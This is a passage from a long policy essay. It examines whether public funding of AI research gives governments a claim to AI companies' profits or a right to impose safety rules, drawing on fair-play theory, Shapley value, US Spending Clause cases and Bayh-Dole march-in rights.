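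Intention matters to Mazzucato's broader case that governments can choose promising technologies in advance, but it matters much less to a claim to a return, since a lucky investor still gets the profit. Mingardi weakens that claim more by citing the economic historian Price Fishback, who accepted that military money was enough to develop the early internet technologies but added that "arguably it was not necessary". If someone else would have done the research anyway, the public contributed less to the result.

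### Whether taxes and growth already repay the public

Ezell's main reply to Lutnick is that taxpayers already get their return. He says nobody asks what the government earns from roads or national parks, and he thinks research is no different. He cites an estimate that university research parks generated $33 billion in federal tax revenue in a single year, more than twenty times what half of the royalties would raise.

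That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the $33 billion seems to include all the activity in the parks, and many of the companies there would have paid taxes elsewhere if the parks did not exist. A fair figure would include only the tax that the government would not have collected without federal research.

The growth figures have similar problems. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) reports the coalition's latest estimate, based on self-reported data, that federally funded research at universities and nonprofits led to $3.3 trillion of economic output between 1996 and 2025. The coalition's estimate a year earlier was nearly $2 trillion. New activity cannot explain the increase, because the coalition attributes no more than $577 billion to the whole period from 2021 to 2025. It presumably changed its method or its price basis. Gross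 output also counts the same goods more than once as they pass from supplier to manufacturer, and only a fraction of it reaches the Treasury as tax.

Ezell's reply is strong even without the figures. Grants for basic research pay for knowledge that anyone can use, so a company that profits from it is doing what the grants were meant to encourage. Laplane and Mazzucato answer that the public may never be repaid, because companies avoid taxes and broad patents on early discoveries can stop others from building on them. They are right about both problems, but a government can address them by changing the law for everyone. Tax avoidance does the same harm to the budget whether or not the company used public research.

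### Agreeing the terms in advance

A government that wants a share of the revenue can ask for it when it funds the research, as Israel has done for decades. Under a 1984 law, successful projects with public support pay the country's innovation agency royalties on their sales.

The US Commerce Department has also begun to ask for a return on research funding. When its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for semiconductor research in September 2025, it warned applicants that they might have to provide equity, royalties, patent licences or a share of revenue (NIST 2025). In *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), the law firm Covington called this a departure from earlier programmes under the same legislation.

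The clause survived an amendment in April 2026. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) also allows the agency to invest in whole companies instead of particular projects. NIST makes the awards through other transaction agreements, which are flexible federal contracts outside the Bayh-Dole Act, so it can negotiate the terms case by case. AI work qualifies only if it relates directly to advanced chip research, so a developer could not get an award simply to train a language model.

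New York City has made a similar bargain on a smaller scale. Custer (2026) reports in *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer* that the city awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum laboratory, and the university will put in another $255 million. The city gets seats on the laboratory's executive board and a share of revenue from the laboratory's technologies. It is paying only about a tenth of the cost, so it got the board seats by asking for them before it paid rather than through the size of its contribution.

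Thomas Woodson proposes a general rule for federal research in Issues in Science and Technology's *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*. His plan has three tiers:

1. A company that uses a federally funded invention pays nothing until it has recovered its early costs, such as patent fees, lawyers and laboratory work.
2. It then pays perhaps 5 to 10 percent of net profits until the government has received some multiple of its original investment.
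3. If it becomes a blockbuster, with annual revenue above, say, $500 million, it pays around 20 percent of profits until the initial patents expire.

Suppose a $5 million grant produced the invention, and the law set the multiple at three. A company paying 10 percent of its $50 million in annual net profits would pay the $15 million in three years. If its revenue later reached $1 billion and its profits $200 million, it would owe $40 million a year until the patents expired. Woodson would put the money into a science fund or distribute it to taxpayers. He expects critics to warn that the plan would discourage private investors, and replies that start-ups would still pay nothing in their early stages.

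The economist Dean Baker criticises the plan from the other side in *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He focuses on prescription drugs, where he thinks patent monopolies lead companies to misrepresent their products and distort research. He objects that giving the government a cut would leave those monopolies in place. He would rather have public money pay for drug development through approval, so that manufacturers could sell cheap generic versions from the first day.

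Woodson's plan would collect very little from AI companies for research that public agencies have already funded. It depends on patents, and a 1986 patent on backpropagation would have expired in the mid-2000s, long before anyone sold a large language model. A patent on the Montreal attention method of 2014 would probably still be in force, but Canadian money paid for that work.

### Fair play

Hart gave the fairness argument its modern form in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right to similar restraint from everyone who benefited. John Rawls spelled out the conditions in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The scheme must be just, benefit its members, depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and require some sacrifice from those who cooperate.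 Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme is obliged to do their part when their turn comes.

Publicly funded science fits this description fairly well. Taxpayers give up income, scientists give up the chance to keep their findings secret, and anyone can use the results. The argument also avoids the investor argument's biggest weakness, which is that the agency and the company never made an agreement, because on Rawls's account the obligation comes from accepting the benefits.

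Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example. Some residents of a neighbourhood set up a public address system and assign every adult one day a year to run it, by playing records, reading the news or telling stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window. Nozick thinks the man does not have to give up his day when it comes, because he never agreed to the scheme and his neighbours cannot obligate him by giving him something he did not ask for.

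AI developers differ from Nozick's listener, who received the broadcasts whether he wanted them or not. A company has to find a paper, read it and build on it, and some companies hired the scientists who wrote the papers. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it, and the companies clearly accepted the publicly funded research.

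Someone on Nozick's side could still object that the scientists offered their papers to everybody for free, and that accepting a free offer creates no debt. But a public library also lends its books for free, and a resident who borrows them while dodging the taxes that fund it treats the neighbours unfairly. So the fair-play argument probably does show that companies owe something.

It is hard to say what the companies owe. Hart's principle calls for similar restraint, or roughly the same kind of contribution that others made. Taxpayers paid their taxes, so a company should pay its own. Scientists published their findings, so a company that builds on open research should perhaps publish some of its own. Google published the transformer in 2017, and developers that now keep their methods secret look worse by this standard. But the principle gives no reason to charge AI companies more than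 the many other businesses that use public research, and it does not entitle the Treasury to a share of their profits.

### Common inheritance

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly, whose work Laplane and Mazzucato cite, make a broader argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). Americans produce roughly fifteen times as much per hour worked as they did in 1870, though they are not fifteen times as talented or hard-working. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that nobody alive can claim to deserve most of what that knowledge produces, and that society should share much more of it, largely through taxes on very high incomes and large estates.

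Sanders applies a version of this to AI. He writes that Norway and Alaska put oil revenue into public funds, and that AI draws on a public resource far more valuable than oil, the accumulated knowledge and labour of mankind. He lists scientific research among the things AI was built on, alongside songs, videos and conversations, but he never mentions research grants or discusses who paid for the research. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument and demands full public ownership. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, Sanders and allied economists say that AI models are built entirely on what humanity has written, made and learned. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since the models also needed chips, electricity and engineers.

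This claim does not depend on research funding, so neither proof that a company paid for all its own research nor mistakes in Mazzucato's history would refute it.

Who has a claim would also change. Developers collect text from all over the world, including countries that never funded AI research, but Sanders wants his fund to pay the American people. His reasoning would give a novelist in Nigeria as good a claim as a taxpayer in Ohio.

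Sanders also mixes the inheritance argument with an accusation that the companies took creative work without permission or payment. A fund for all citizens is a poor remedy for theft, because it would pay many people from whom the companies took nothing and leave out foreign authors whose work they used.

The best reply to the inheritance argument is that using knowledge does not use it up. Unlike a barrel of oil that has been sold, a physics textbook is still available to everyone else after a company trains a model on it. Everyone inherits the same published knowledge, so the inheritance cannot explain why one company built a successful model and another did not. Sanders could answer that AI is different because the models compete with the people whose work trained them, but that would be a reason to compensate the people who lose income, whoever funded the research.

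Alperovitz and Daly's argument also has a gap. They may be right that nobody deserves a great fortune, but it does not follow that the public owns it. Nozick held that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve, as long as they got them through fair exchange or gift. Even if Nozick is wrong, the argument applies to every business, because every business relies on what earlier generations learned. Alperovitz and Daly accept this, and their argument fits general taxation well, but it does not single out AI developers.

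### Dividing the credit

*Wealth Creation and the Entrepreneurial State* notes that arguments about who should receive what often try to link rewards to contributions. Mazzucato tends to show the public's contribution by imagining a company without it. In an essay that PubAffairs Bruxelles also published as *Resisting digital feudalism*, she asks what Google would be without the DARPA-funded internet.

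Suppose that an AI model needed both public research and private capital, and that it is worth 100 after everyone has covered their costs. Without either one, the model would be worth nothing, so each seems to have contributed 100. These contributions add up to 200, but there is only 100 to divide. Mazzucato's question about Google has the same problem, because asking it about Google's investors would also produce a dramatic answer.

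In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Contributors join one at a time, and each one's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Here, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100, so the research and the capital each average 50.

Now suppose the company could have redone the research itself for 30, so capital alone would have produced 70. If the research is counted first, it adds nothing and the capital adds 100, as before. If the capital is counted first, it adds 70 and the research adds only 30. The public's average contribution is 15 and the company's is 85.

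In this example the public's share is half of what the company would have lost without public research, including the cost of any delay. If redoing the research had cost 10, the public would get 5, and if it had cost 80, the public would get 40. Nobody knows what that loss would have been for backpropagation or attention, and people who argue about the public's share of AI are largely guessing at it.

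The company may be replaceable too. If two rival companies could each have built the model from the same public research, the public's share rises to about 67 and each company's falls to about 17. This case is realistic because several frontier developers sell similar products, and it is the strongest numerical argument for the public.

| Situation | Public share | Company share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and capital both necessary | 50 | 50 |
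| Company could redo the research for 30 | 15 | 85 |
| Either of two rival companies would have been enough | 67 | 33 in total |
| Two governments, research from both necessary | 67 in total | 33 |
| Two governments, research from either enough | 33 in total | 67 |

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide the credit, that would not settle who owes what. A training run needs electricity as much as it needs backpropagation. Nobody thinks this entitles the power company to a large share of the model, because the company agreed to sell electricity at a price and the developer paid it. The research agencies also agreed to terms. They typically asked scientists to do the work and report the results, and most scientists did.

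### Which public has the claim

Credit is harder to divide when several governments paid for the research. If American research, Canadian research and private capital were all necessary, Shapley's method gives each a third of the credit. The combined public share is then 67 percent, up from 50 percent when only one government took part. The number of governments involved is an odd reason for a company to owe more.

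If research from either country would have been enough, each government gets about 17 and the company gets 67. Backpropagation looks more like this case, since several people reached it independently with different funding. Nothing would have been lost unless both governments' funding were taken away, in which case everything would have been. Each side in the debate could pick the calculation that suits it.

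When Lutnick talks about what taxpayers deserve, he means American taxpayers. But if funding research makes a government an investor in whatever companies later build with it, Canada would have a claim on American developers for the attention method. The United States would have claims on Canadian, European and Chinese companies that used research funded by DARPA and the NSF. Nobody has tried to work out what is owed, and many of the claims would presumably cancel out.

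Governments fund open research partly because other governments do the same and each country can use what the others publish. This arrangement resembles the cooperative schemes Rawls described, and its main rule is that members publish openly. A government that began charging foreign companies for old papers would break that rule, and other governments could retaliate.

The taxpayers have also changed. Some who paid for DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s have died, and many of today's taxpayers had not been born. This objection is weaker, because a government continues much as a company does, and a company's current shareholders collect on investments made long before they bought their shares.

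### Adding a claim after the money is spent

Most early public funding for AI came with no condition about later profits, and American contract law makes it hard to add one now. A promise is generally binding only if it is made in exchange for something, and a past benefit does not qualify. If a developer signed a contract today that listed a 1980s Navy grant as the only thing it received in return, a court would probably refuse to enforce it.

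Chan and Tierney, lawyers sympathetic to royalty sharing, accept a similar limit for university patents. The Bayh-Dole Act lets the government use funded inventions without paying, but it does not entitle the government to royalties. A royalty share would therefore need a new law or new terms in future grants. They say that new grant terms would leave existing arrangements alone but might take years or even decades to bring in much money. They consider a voluntary agreement most practical, in which universities would share royalties in exchange for federal help with expensive patent lawsuits.

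The Commerce Department added a claim after an award when it asked Intel for a 10 percent stake, which is now worth five times what the government paid, according to The Nation (2026). Intel had a reason to agree because the government still held much of the money. Officials have no such leverage over a developer that merely benefited from a grant a university spent forty years ago.

A legislature can also seek money for past public support by imposing a tax, which requires no earlier agreement. In 1997 the British government collected about £5 billion in a one-off tax on privatised utilities, arguing that the state had sold them too cheaply. Congress could tax AI companies on similar grounds. The funding history would help persuade voters that the tax was fair, but Congress could impose the same tax on companies that had never used public research.

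Surprise charges also affect what people do next. The Bayh-Dole Coalition argues that even a revenue share agreed in advance would discourage companies from licensing university inventions, and Congress dropped a repayment clause from the 1980 bill. A charge imposed decades after the research would be harder to plan for. It might make companies hesitate to work with publicly funded laboratories on a successor to the transformer, though it could not discourage anyone from using backpropagation, which every developer already uses.

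## Whether an entitlement would include the right to set safety rules

If AI companies owe the public something for the research they drew on, they might owe money, access to their models or some openness about their methods. Safety terms go further, because they restrict what a company may do with its own product. Funders in other settings sometimes get that kind of say, but how much depends on what they provided and what they agreed to.

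### What lenders, shareholders and donors may demand

Bank loans to companies usually include covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave. They may stop the borrower from selling its main assets or taking on much more debt, and they usually require regular accounts. Covenants protect the bank's repayment, so they end once the borrower has paid. A bank might insist on safety testing if an accident could ruin the borrower, but it would have little reason to care about harm that fell entirely on strangers. Tesla repaid its federal loan early, which presumably ended whatever say the loan had given the Energy Department.

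Shareholders get more control because they own the company. They elect the directors, vote on mergers and can usually inspect some of the records. A government with 5 percent of a frontier developer could propose a testing policy but not impose one, while a majority owner could replace the directors with people who would adopt it. The research grants bought no shares, so the public would first have to turn its claim into shares to get this kind of control.

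A research agency is most like a donor. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton University $35 million to prepare graduate students for careers in government. Their family sued in 2002, arguing that Princeton had spent money on other things and that too few graduates were going into government. The two sides settled in 2008. The family had a serious argument about how Princeton used the gift, but it had no claim on the graduates, who could take any job they liked. AI developers are in roughly the graduates' position, because they learned from research that an agency had paid someone else to do.

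A health inspector, by contrast, can close a restaurant that never received public money. Lawmakers gave inspectors that power because a dirty kitchen can poison customers, who cannot inspect it themselves. The power lasts as long as the restaurant is open, and the owner cannot end it by repaying anyone.

Safety terms look much more like an inspector's orders than like the conditions a lender or donor may set. A debt is also a strange basis for them, because a company can pay it off. If developers had to test their models only because they owed the public for backpropagation and attention, a developer could pay what it owed and stop testing, even though its next model would be just as dangerous.

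### Reasons for safety rules that need no funding history

One reason is democratic authority. People under the same government disagree about how much risk to accept from AI, but they need a common rule because a dangerous model can harm people whether or not they would have allowed it. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that voting is a respectful way to settle such disputes because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. On this view, an elected legislature may set testing rules because it represents the people who have to live with the results. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers that sell in Europe whether or not European research agencies helped them.

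This equality fits badly with a claim based on payment. If paying for research gave people a say, those who paid more tax should have a larger say, and those who paid none should have none. People who invoke the taxpayer rarely want that. They mean that the public as a whole should decide, which is already the democratic argument.

Democratic authority is also an incomplete basis for setting safety rules, because AI can harm people in countries whose citizens had no vote on those rules. For example, a Kenyan hospital could lose its records in a cyberattack carried out with an American model. Past public funding does not solve this problem, since Kenyan taxpayers did not pay for DARPA's programmes either.

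Safety rules also protect people from risks they never accepted. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict someone's freedom to prevent harm to others. Unlike a mountaineer who accepts the danger of a climb, the patients of that hospital had no part in the decision to release the model.

Developers' own reasons to avoid accidents can be too weak. Suppose a round of testing costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The testing is worth $5 billion to society. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so the testing is worth only $200 million to them. They would save money by skipping it, even if the courts made the company pay as much of the damages as it could. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, and regulation is a common remedy.

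The numbers are invented, and nobody can say with any confidence how likely an AI disaster is or how much a given test would reduce the chance. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will reasonably oppose an expensive rule. But these disagreements are about how dangerous a model is and what a test can find, which a legislature would need to know to write a sensible rule and can't learn from the history of research grants.

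### Whether funding history adds anything

A serious objection is that these two reasons make the funding argument redundant. Governments don't need the funding history if democratic authority and the protection of others already justify safety rules, and the funding history cannot replace those reasons if they fail to justify the rules.

Governments don't need an entitlement based on research funding to set safety rules. Imagine two developers whose models can both break into hospital computers. One learned from published, publicly funded research, while the other worked everything out from scratch with private money, though this is unlikely. Nobody would let the second developer skip testing because it had not benefited from public funding. In a real example of the reverse case, Dragon Systems grew out of DARPA's speech programme and sold dictation software that posed very little danger.

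Past research funding is a poor substitute for the usual grounds for safety rules. If models turn out to be harmless, a Navy grant from the 1980s does not create a risk for the rules to address. If Congress votes down a testing rule, an official who imposes it anyway in the name of taxpayers overrides their elected representatives. And if a rule violates a constitutional right, for instance by forbidding a model to criticise the president, an old research grant does not make the rule constitutional.

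I think this defeats the idea that past funding is by itself a reason for safety rules, but funding can still matter because reasons often work together. A legislator who is unsure whether the danger warrants a costly test has to weigh that danger against the developer's claim to be left alone, and the funding history can weaken that claim.

The history of public research funding is most obviously useful for answering a company that objects to safety rules on the grounds that it built its product alone, since the publicly funded work shows that no developer did. The objection would fail even if it were true, because a person who builds a car alone in a garage still needs working brakes to drive it on a public road. Still, politicians often hear this complaint, and the history is an easy way to answer it.

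The history better supports demands for information. Lenders receive accounts, shareholders can see records, donors expect reports and health inspectors can enter restaurant kitchens. Information is the one thing all four may ask for, so anyone who thinks the public is owed something should find this demand the easiest to accept. The fair-play argument also supports it, because developers learned from work that scientists published. A developer that benefited from their openness has a weak case for refusing to report its own safety test results. The argument would not require developers to disclose model weights, which a criminal could use. It would also support only reporting, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

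Past public funding can also justify asking for safety terms when a company wants new public support. Research agencies can't enforce safety terms they never attached to earlier grants, but an agency that offers a developer $100 million worth of computing time today could require it to let outside evaluators test any model it trains with that time. The developer would owe the testing because it accepted the offer, and the earlier funding would only be a reason for the agency to include the requirement.

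### What the US Constitution allows in exchange for money

The Spending Clause of the US Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to money it spends for the general welfare. The conditions can go well beyond how the recipient uses the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) lists several that the Supreme Court has upheld, including one that required universities to give military recruiters the same access to campus as other employers. But a condition works like a term in a contract, and the Court has limited what such a contract can do.

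The most important limit for AI is that a funding condition binds only those who agreed to it. In the Supreme Court's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), Damon Landor, a Rastafarian prisoner, said he showed prison officers a court ruling protecting his uncut hair, and that they threw the ruling away and shaved his head. The prison system had accepted federal money under a law protecting prisoners' religious practice. Landor sued the officers personally and lost 6–3 because they had never made an agreement with the federal government. He argued that their salaries came partly from federal funds, but the majority replied that this theory would let Congress regulate almost anyone whom federal money eventually reached.

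A developer that read a federally funded paper is further from having agreed to anything than those officers were, since it received ideas rather than money. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent accused the majority of inventing a new limit, but even without that limit it would be hard to argue that someone who read a paper had agreed to the terms of the grant that funded it.

The Supreme Court contrasted Congress's spending power with powers that let it regulate directly, such as its power over interstate commerce. Airlines, for example, must hold federal certificates whether or not they accept federal money. Companies that sell AI models across the country are also engaged in interstate commerce, so Congress could very probably require them to test their models without having paid them anything, which would make an entitlement based on research funding redundant.

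Conditions must also be clear in advance. *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) concerned a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The state had accepted federal money under a law that said such people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" setting. The Supreme Court held that this was a general statement of policy and did not oblige the state to provide the treatment, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of the money. A grant's general call for responsible AI development would probably be unenforceable for the same reason. An agency also cannot now add a clear condition to a grant that ended in 1986.

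A condition must also relate to the purpose of the spending. In *South Dakota v Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, a law requiring the transportation secretary to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, had challenged the law, but the Court reasoned that the drinking age affected safety on interstate roads. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose dissent is reproduced in the O'Connor Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole*, thought the connection to building highways too weak. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the spending. A testing requirement attached to a grant for AI computing would easily pass, but one attached to farm subsidies might not.

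Congress may not coerce a state into accepting conditions on federal money. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to nearly all adults below 133 percent of the poverty line. States that refused could lose all their existing and new Medicaid money. In the 2012 opinion reprinted in Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head". States that refused to expand Medicaid risked more than 10 percent of their budgets, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget over its drinking age. The Court let the expansion go ahead but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid funds away from states that refused.

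The best-known limit on funding conditions for private recipients protects their speech. A 2003 law funded work against HIV/AIDS abroad, but only by groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infection. The Supreme Court ruled for them, six to two, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). The government could bar the use of its money to promote prostitution, because that defined what the programme would pay for, but it could not make the groups adopt its opinion as their own, because they would then have to hold to it even in work they paid for themselves. When the case returned, the Court refused the same protection to the groups' foreign affiliates in a 2020 decision of the same name, since foreign organisations abroad have no First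 Amendment rights.

An agency could therefore pay an AI developer to test models and forbid it to spend the money on lobbying, but could not require it to endorse the government's AI policy. The 2013 ruling protects a recipient's speech outside the programme, but not all its other activities. Requiring a developer to improve the security of all its models would not obviously violate the ruling. Restricting what all those models may tell users would be much more open to challenge, though courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as the developer's speech.

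| Case | Limit on funding conditions | Does it protect private recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pennhurst* (1981) | Congress must state them clearly in advance | Yes |
| *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) | They must relate to the purpose of the spending | Probably |
| *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) | They must not coerce | Doubtful, since the rule protects states from federal control |
| *Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | They must not control the recipient's speech outside the programme | Yes, and the recipients in the case were private |
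| *Landor* (2026) | They bind only those who agreed | Yes |

The doubt about coercion matters because a company may come to depend on the government. When private nursing homes complained that they could not survive without Medicare and Medicaid, a federal district court answered that their participation was voluntary. A court would probably give the same answer to a developer that had built its business around federal money.

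Officials who want to add safety terms to grants also need permission from Congress, which controls federal spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department required applicants for 2017 and 2018 police grants to certify that they followed a law on sharing immigration information. Three federal appeals courts ruled that Congress had not authorised the requirement, and a fourth ruled that it had. An agency that added AI testing requirements to its grants on the president's instructions could expect similar lawsuits.

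The largest weakness of funding conditions is that a company that dislikes them can turn the money down. Grove City College in Pennsylvania did this after losing a 1984 case about the conditions attached to its students' federal grants. Frontier developers can raise enormous sums from private investors, so most could refuse more easily than a small college. University researchers depend much more on federal grants and would find it hard to refuse, but they don't train the most capable models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Employing the Anti-Leveraging Test to Effectively Protect Grantee Speech* raises the worry that the government will use reliance on grants to pressure people outside government.

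### A right to weaken safeguards

If paying for research entitles the government to set terms, it could set bad ones. It could tell a developer to release a model before testing is finished, or to remove safeguards that make the model refuse certain military requests. The Pentagon and Anthropic are already in a dispute over limits that the company wanted to place on military use. The *Landor* majority made a similar point with two examples from opposite sides of American politics. If federal money alone gave Congress power over everyone the money reached, Congress could make university coaches let transgender athletes play women's sports, and it could also forbid doctors to give children certain vaccines.

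Protecting people from risk is a different basis for setting rules than funding research, because it favours safety from the start. A government that relies on it to weaken a safeguard has to argue that the danger is small or that the benefits justify it, and others can check that argument.

A legislature can vote for weaker safety rules as easily as for stronger ones, but it has to do so in public, and voters can remove its members. When an agency relaxes a rule, a court can ask whether it had good reasons. Terms that officials negotiate with a single company are harder for outsiders to see, and a government that also held shares in the company would profit from an early launch.

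Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that governments should stay out of AI altogether. He argues mainly against a publicly run model and Sanders's plan for public ownership. He says the government is too slow to compete, citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, and that politicians would load the project with requirements such as union labour. He also warns that whoever held power would shape the model, for instance by deciding whether it should trust the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times more.

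Most of this is an argument against the government making AI, and it has little bearing on whether the government should require others to test what they make. Aviation regulators, for example, set safety rules for airliners without building them. The complaint about competence partly applies to testing too, because evaluators who cannot keep up with the models will miss dangers and delay harmless products.

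His warning about political influence is the strongest part, and it applies to anyone who wants the public to control AI because it paid for the research. Each new administration would inherit a general right to set terms. A safety law can be much narrower, listing what an agency may test for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and giving it no say over which newspapers a model relies on.

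## How march-in rights work under the Bayh-Dole Act

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, US federal agencies keep some rights over inventions they paid for, though past funding gives the government no general right to set safety terms. The best known of these rights, the march-in right, lets an agency require the owner of such an invention to license it to someone else. Agencies have received about a dozen requests to use it and have refused them all.

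### The bargain of 1980

Before 1980, federal agencies had different rules about who owned the inventions they paid for, and the government held some 28,000 patents. In Issues in Science and Technology, Thomas Woodson writes that companies had licensed very few of them. Senators Birch Bayh, a Democrat, and Bob Dole, a Republican, argued that taxpayers got nothing from research that nobody turned into products. Their law lets universities, other nonprofit organisations and small businesses own and license the patents on their inventions. In exchange, recipients have to report each invention, try to get it used and leave the government certain rights. President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983.

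The 28,000 patents were weaker evidence for the change than they sounded. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996 that many came from defence contractors who could have kept them but chose not to, presumably because they saw little money in them. Recipients still make that choice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied inventions from the 2020 to 2024 financial years. Its *Technology Transfer* (2026) reports that recipients declined title to about 21 percent of them, most often because the inventions had little commercial potential.

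The Senate passed the repayment clause, but Congress later dropped it. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition, as Zhang reports, this was because federal agencies concluded that repayment would discourage companies from licensing.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, opposed all private title to federally funded inventions. He told Congress that the public had paid for them and that any citizen should be free to use them. His objection is strongest for something like a laboratory method, which other scientists can use as it is. It is weaker for a possible new drug, because a company that pays for years of clinical trials wants protection against copies. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2025), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, argues more generally that most federally funded inventions are at too early a stage to become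 useful products without substantial private investment.

### Who owns an invention at the start

The Act applies to subject inventions, meaning inventions conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement. It does not automatically give them to the inventor's university, as the Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a dispute over a method for measuring HIV in blood. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, had helped develop the method, partly with federal money. He had promised in writing to assign his inventions to Stanford. He then visited Cetus, a biotechnology company, to learn a laboratory technique, and signed a form that immediately assigned to Cetus whatever he invented as a result. Roche later bought that part of Cetus's business and sold HIV test kits, and Stanford sued it.

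Stanford argued that the Act gave it the invention because federal money had supported the work. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that an invention belongs first to its inventor, and that the Act only settles rights between the government and a recipient that has already acquired the invention. The inventor had promised to assign his rights to Stanford in the future, but his agreement with Cetus assigned them immediately.

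The government's rights depend on two contracts, one between the funding agency and the university and one between the university and its researchers. If the university never obtains ownership of an invention, the agency may struggle to claim any rights from whoever does. Since 2018, federal rules have required a university to have its researchers assign federally funded inventions to the university in writing.

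### The rights the government keeps

The broadest right the government keeps is the government-use licence. Under *Disposition of rights* (35 U.S.C. 202), the funding agency may use a subject invention anywhere in the world without paying, and may have others use it on the government's behalf. The licence is permanent, and the agency does not have to show that the owner did anything wrong. But it covers only work for the government. When Northwestern University sued Moderna for patent infringement over its COVID vaccines, Moderna relied on a licence the university had given the federal government, Moderna's customer. According to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*, the argument failed. A company probably can't count on the government's licence just because the government buys its product.

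Agencies can also ask for regular reports on how owners and licensees are using an invention. The Act treats these reports as confidential, so the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. As a result, taxpayers usually cannot find out whether a company is neglecting an invention they helped fund, although officials can.

The domestic manufacturing rule in section 204 applies when a university or small business gives a company the exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the United States. The company must agree to make products based on the invention substantially in the United States. The agency can waive the rule if the owner tried and failed to find a licensee likely to manufacture there, or if domestic manufacturing is not commercially feasible.

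The government may also take title to an invention if the recipient does not disclose it in reasonable time, does not choose to keep title within two years of disclosure, or does not apply for a patent by the deadline. A federal appeals court applied the disclosure requirement strictly in *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004). Campbell Plastics, a small company, developed parts of a protective mask for the Army under a contract that required it to report inventions on a particular form. It patented a way of welding the mask with sound waves but never reported it on that form, and the Army took title. The company argued that the Army had already seen the details in its drawings and progress reports. The court sided with the Army because the contract required a single clear disclosure, and the company had disclosed the invention only in scattered pieces.

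Loss of title is probably a greater risk for a university than march-in, because courts have enforced it and a university can break the rules by mistake. GAO's study of invention reporting found that recipients struggled with requirements that differed between agencies, and that some agencies received incomplete reports. The government also has more time to act because, as Patel and Yoon note in *Trump Administration To Investigate Harvard's Patents*, regulators in Trump's first term removed a time limit on reclaiming inventions from recipients that broke the rules.

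Before awarding money, an agency can also restrict the recipient's right to title in the funding agreement if it finds "exceptional circumstances". It has to find that the restriction would better serve the Act's purposes and send the Commerce Department a written justification. The Energy Department used this power in 2021 to strengthen manufacturing requirements in its research awards.

### The four grounds for marching in

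Section 203 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *March-in rights*, lets the agency that funded a subject invention require its owner or exclusive licensee to license it to a responsible applicant on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. The agency has to establish at least one of four grounds. The owner has sixty days to appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, and for two of the grounds the decision can't take effect until the appeals are over.

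| Ground | What the agency has to find | Does the decision wait for appeals? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical application | The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to use, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time | Yes |
| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need | No |
| Public use | They do not reasonably satisfy requirements for public use in federal regulations | Yes |
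| Domestic manufacturing | The exclusive licensee never made the required manufacturing agreement and has no waiver, or has broken the agreement | No |

"Safety" in the second ground refers to a need that wider access to the invention could meet. In 2010, after contamination at a factory caused a shortage of the drug Fabrazyme, patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to march in so that a second manufacturer could supply it. The NIH declined, partly because a new manufacturer would have needed years to win approval. The second ground does not let an agency make an owner test a product or take it off the market.

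March-in rights are also limited to the subject invention. An agency cannot normally force a recipient to license its other patents, even those a competitor would need to make the same product. Section 202 allows an exception only if the funding agreement provides for it and the head of the agency has approved that provision in writing.

### Using any patent for a price

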